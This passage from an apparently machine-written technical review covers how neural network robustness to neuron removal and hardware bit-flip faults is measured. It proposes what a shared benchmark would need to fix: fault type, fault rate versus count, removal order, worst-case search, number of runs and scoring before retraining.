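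The habit of treating removal as a way to shrink or explain networks seems to have changed least. Someone who wants a smaller model looks for parts that don't matter and has little reason to search for the most harmful combination of parts to remove. Qin and colleagues searched for one in 2025, but in 2026 *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* still presented its damage measurements as a guide to safe pruning.

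### What a shared benchmark would have to fix

Bolchini and colleagues call for a common measure and a public set of test cases. *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (2026) describes a robustness score reported without the disturbance that produced it as "not a measurement but a convention", so a list of standard networks would not be enough. A benchmark for neural networks would have to specify at least five things.

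**Fault type.** Silencing a neuron, reversing a weight's sign and flipping its top exponent bit each need a separate test, with a stated number format. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), which simulates circuit faults in a system for a particle-physics experiment, notes that injecting faults in software misses some failures in the order of execution. It also cites Ahmadilivani and colleagues' finding that researchers have concentrated on silent errors and rarely studied hangs and crashes.

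Hardware engineers often express the error budget as a fault rate, while security researchers count flipped bits. At a rate of one bit in a million, ResNet-18's 93 million bits would contain about 93 errors, but a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights would contain 112,000. A benchmark with a fixed rate would therefore test the larger model against far more errors, while one with a fixed count would test it at a much lower rate. Reporting both the rate and the count would show this difference.

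The order of removal can decide which of two networks looks sturdier. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two networks that add numbers modulo 31, where the count returns to zero after 30. One relies on a few neurons, and the other spreads the work over many. When the experimenters removed the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the concentrated network stayed above 90% accuracy until it had lost 62% of its neurons, while the other stayed above 90% only until it had lost 20%. This is because many of the concentrated network's neurons were nearly unused. The opposite order would first remove the neurons it relies on.

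The experiment also includes a greedy search, which at each step removes the neuron whose removal lowers accuracy most. This search can miss neurons that do harm only when removed together, like the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Finding the smallest harmful set is probably infeasible in general, since the corresponding problem in network science, dismantling a network with as few removals as possible, is NP-hard. A benchmark could therefore accept new attacks continually and keep the most damaging set found for each network, so that a good score would stand only until someone found a worse attack.

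Studying random removal takes a fixed number of repeated runs. With a standard deviation of 31 points, as in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment, it would take about 107 runs to estimate the average with a standard error of 3 points.

For classifiers, accuracy reported alongside the accuracy expected from guessing would be an adequate performance measure. Language models also need tests that require long written answers, because perplexity can fail to reveal severe damage, as happened with DeepSeek-R1.

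The main score should come from the damaged network before any repair. Retraining could have a separate score, with the amount of computing and the training data fixed in advance. Otherwise, a network that recovers well after a week of training could appear sturdier than one that never failed badly.
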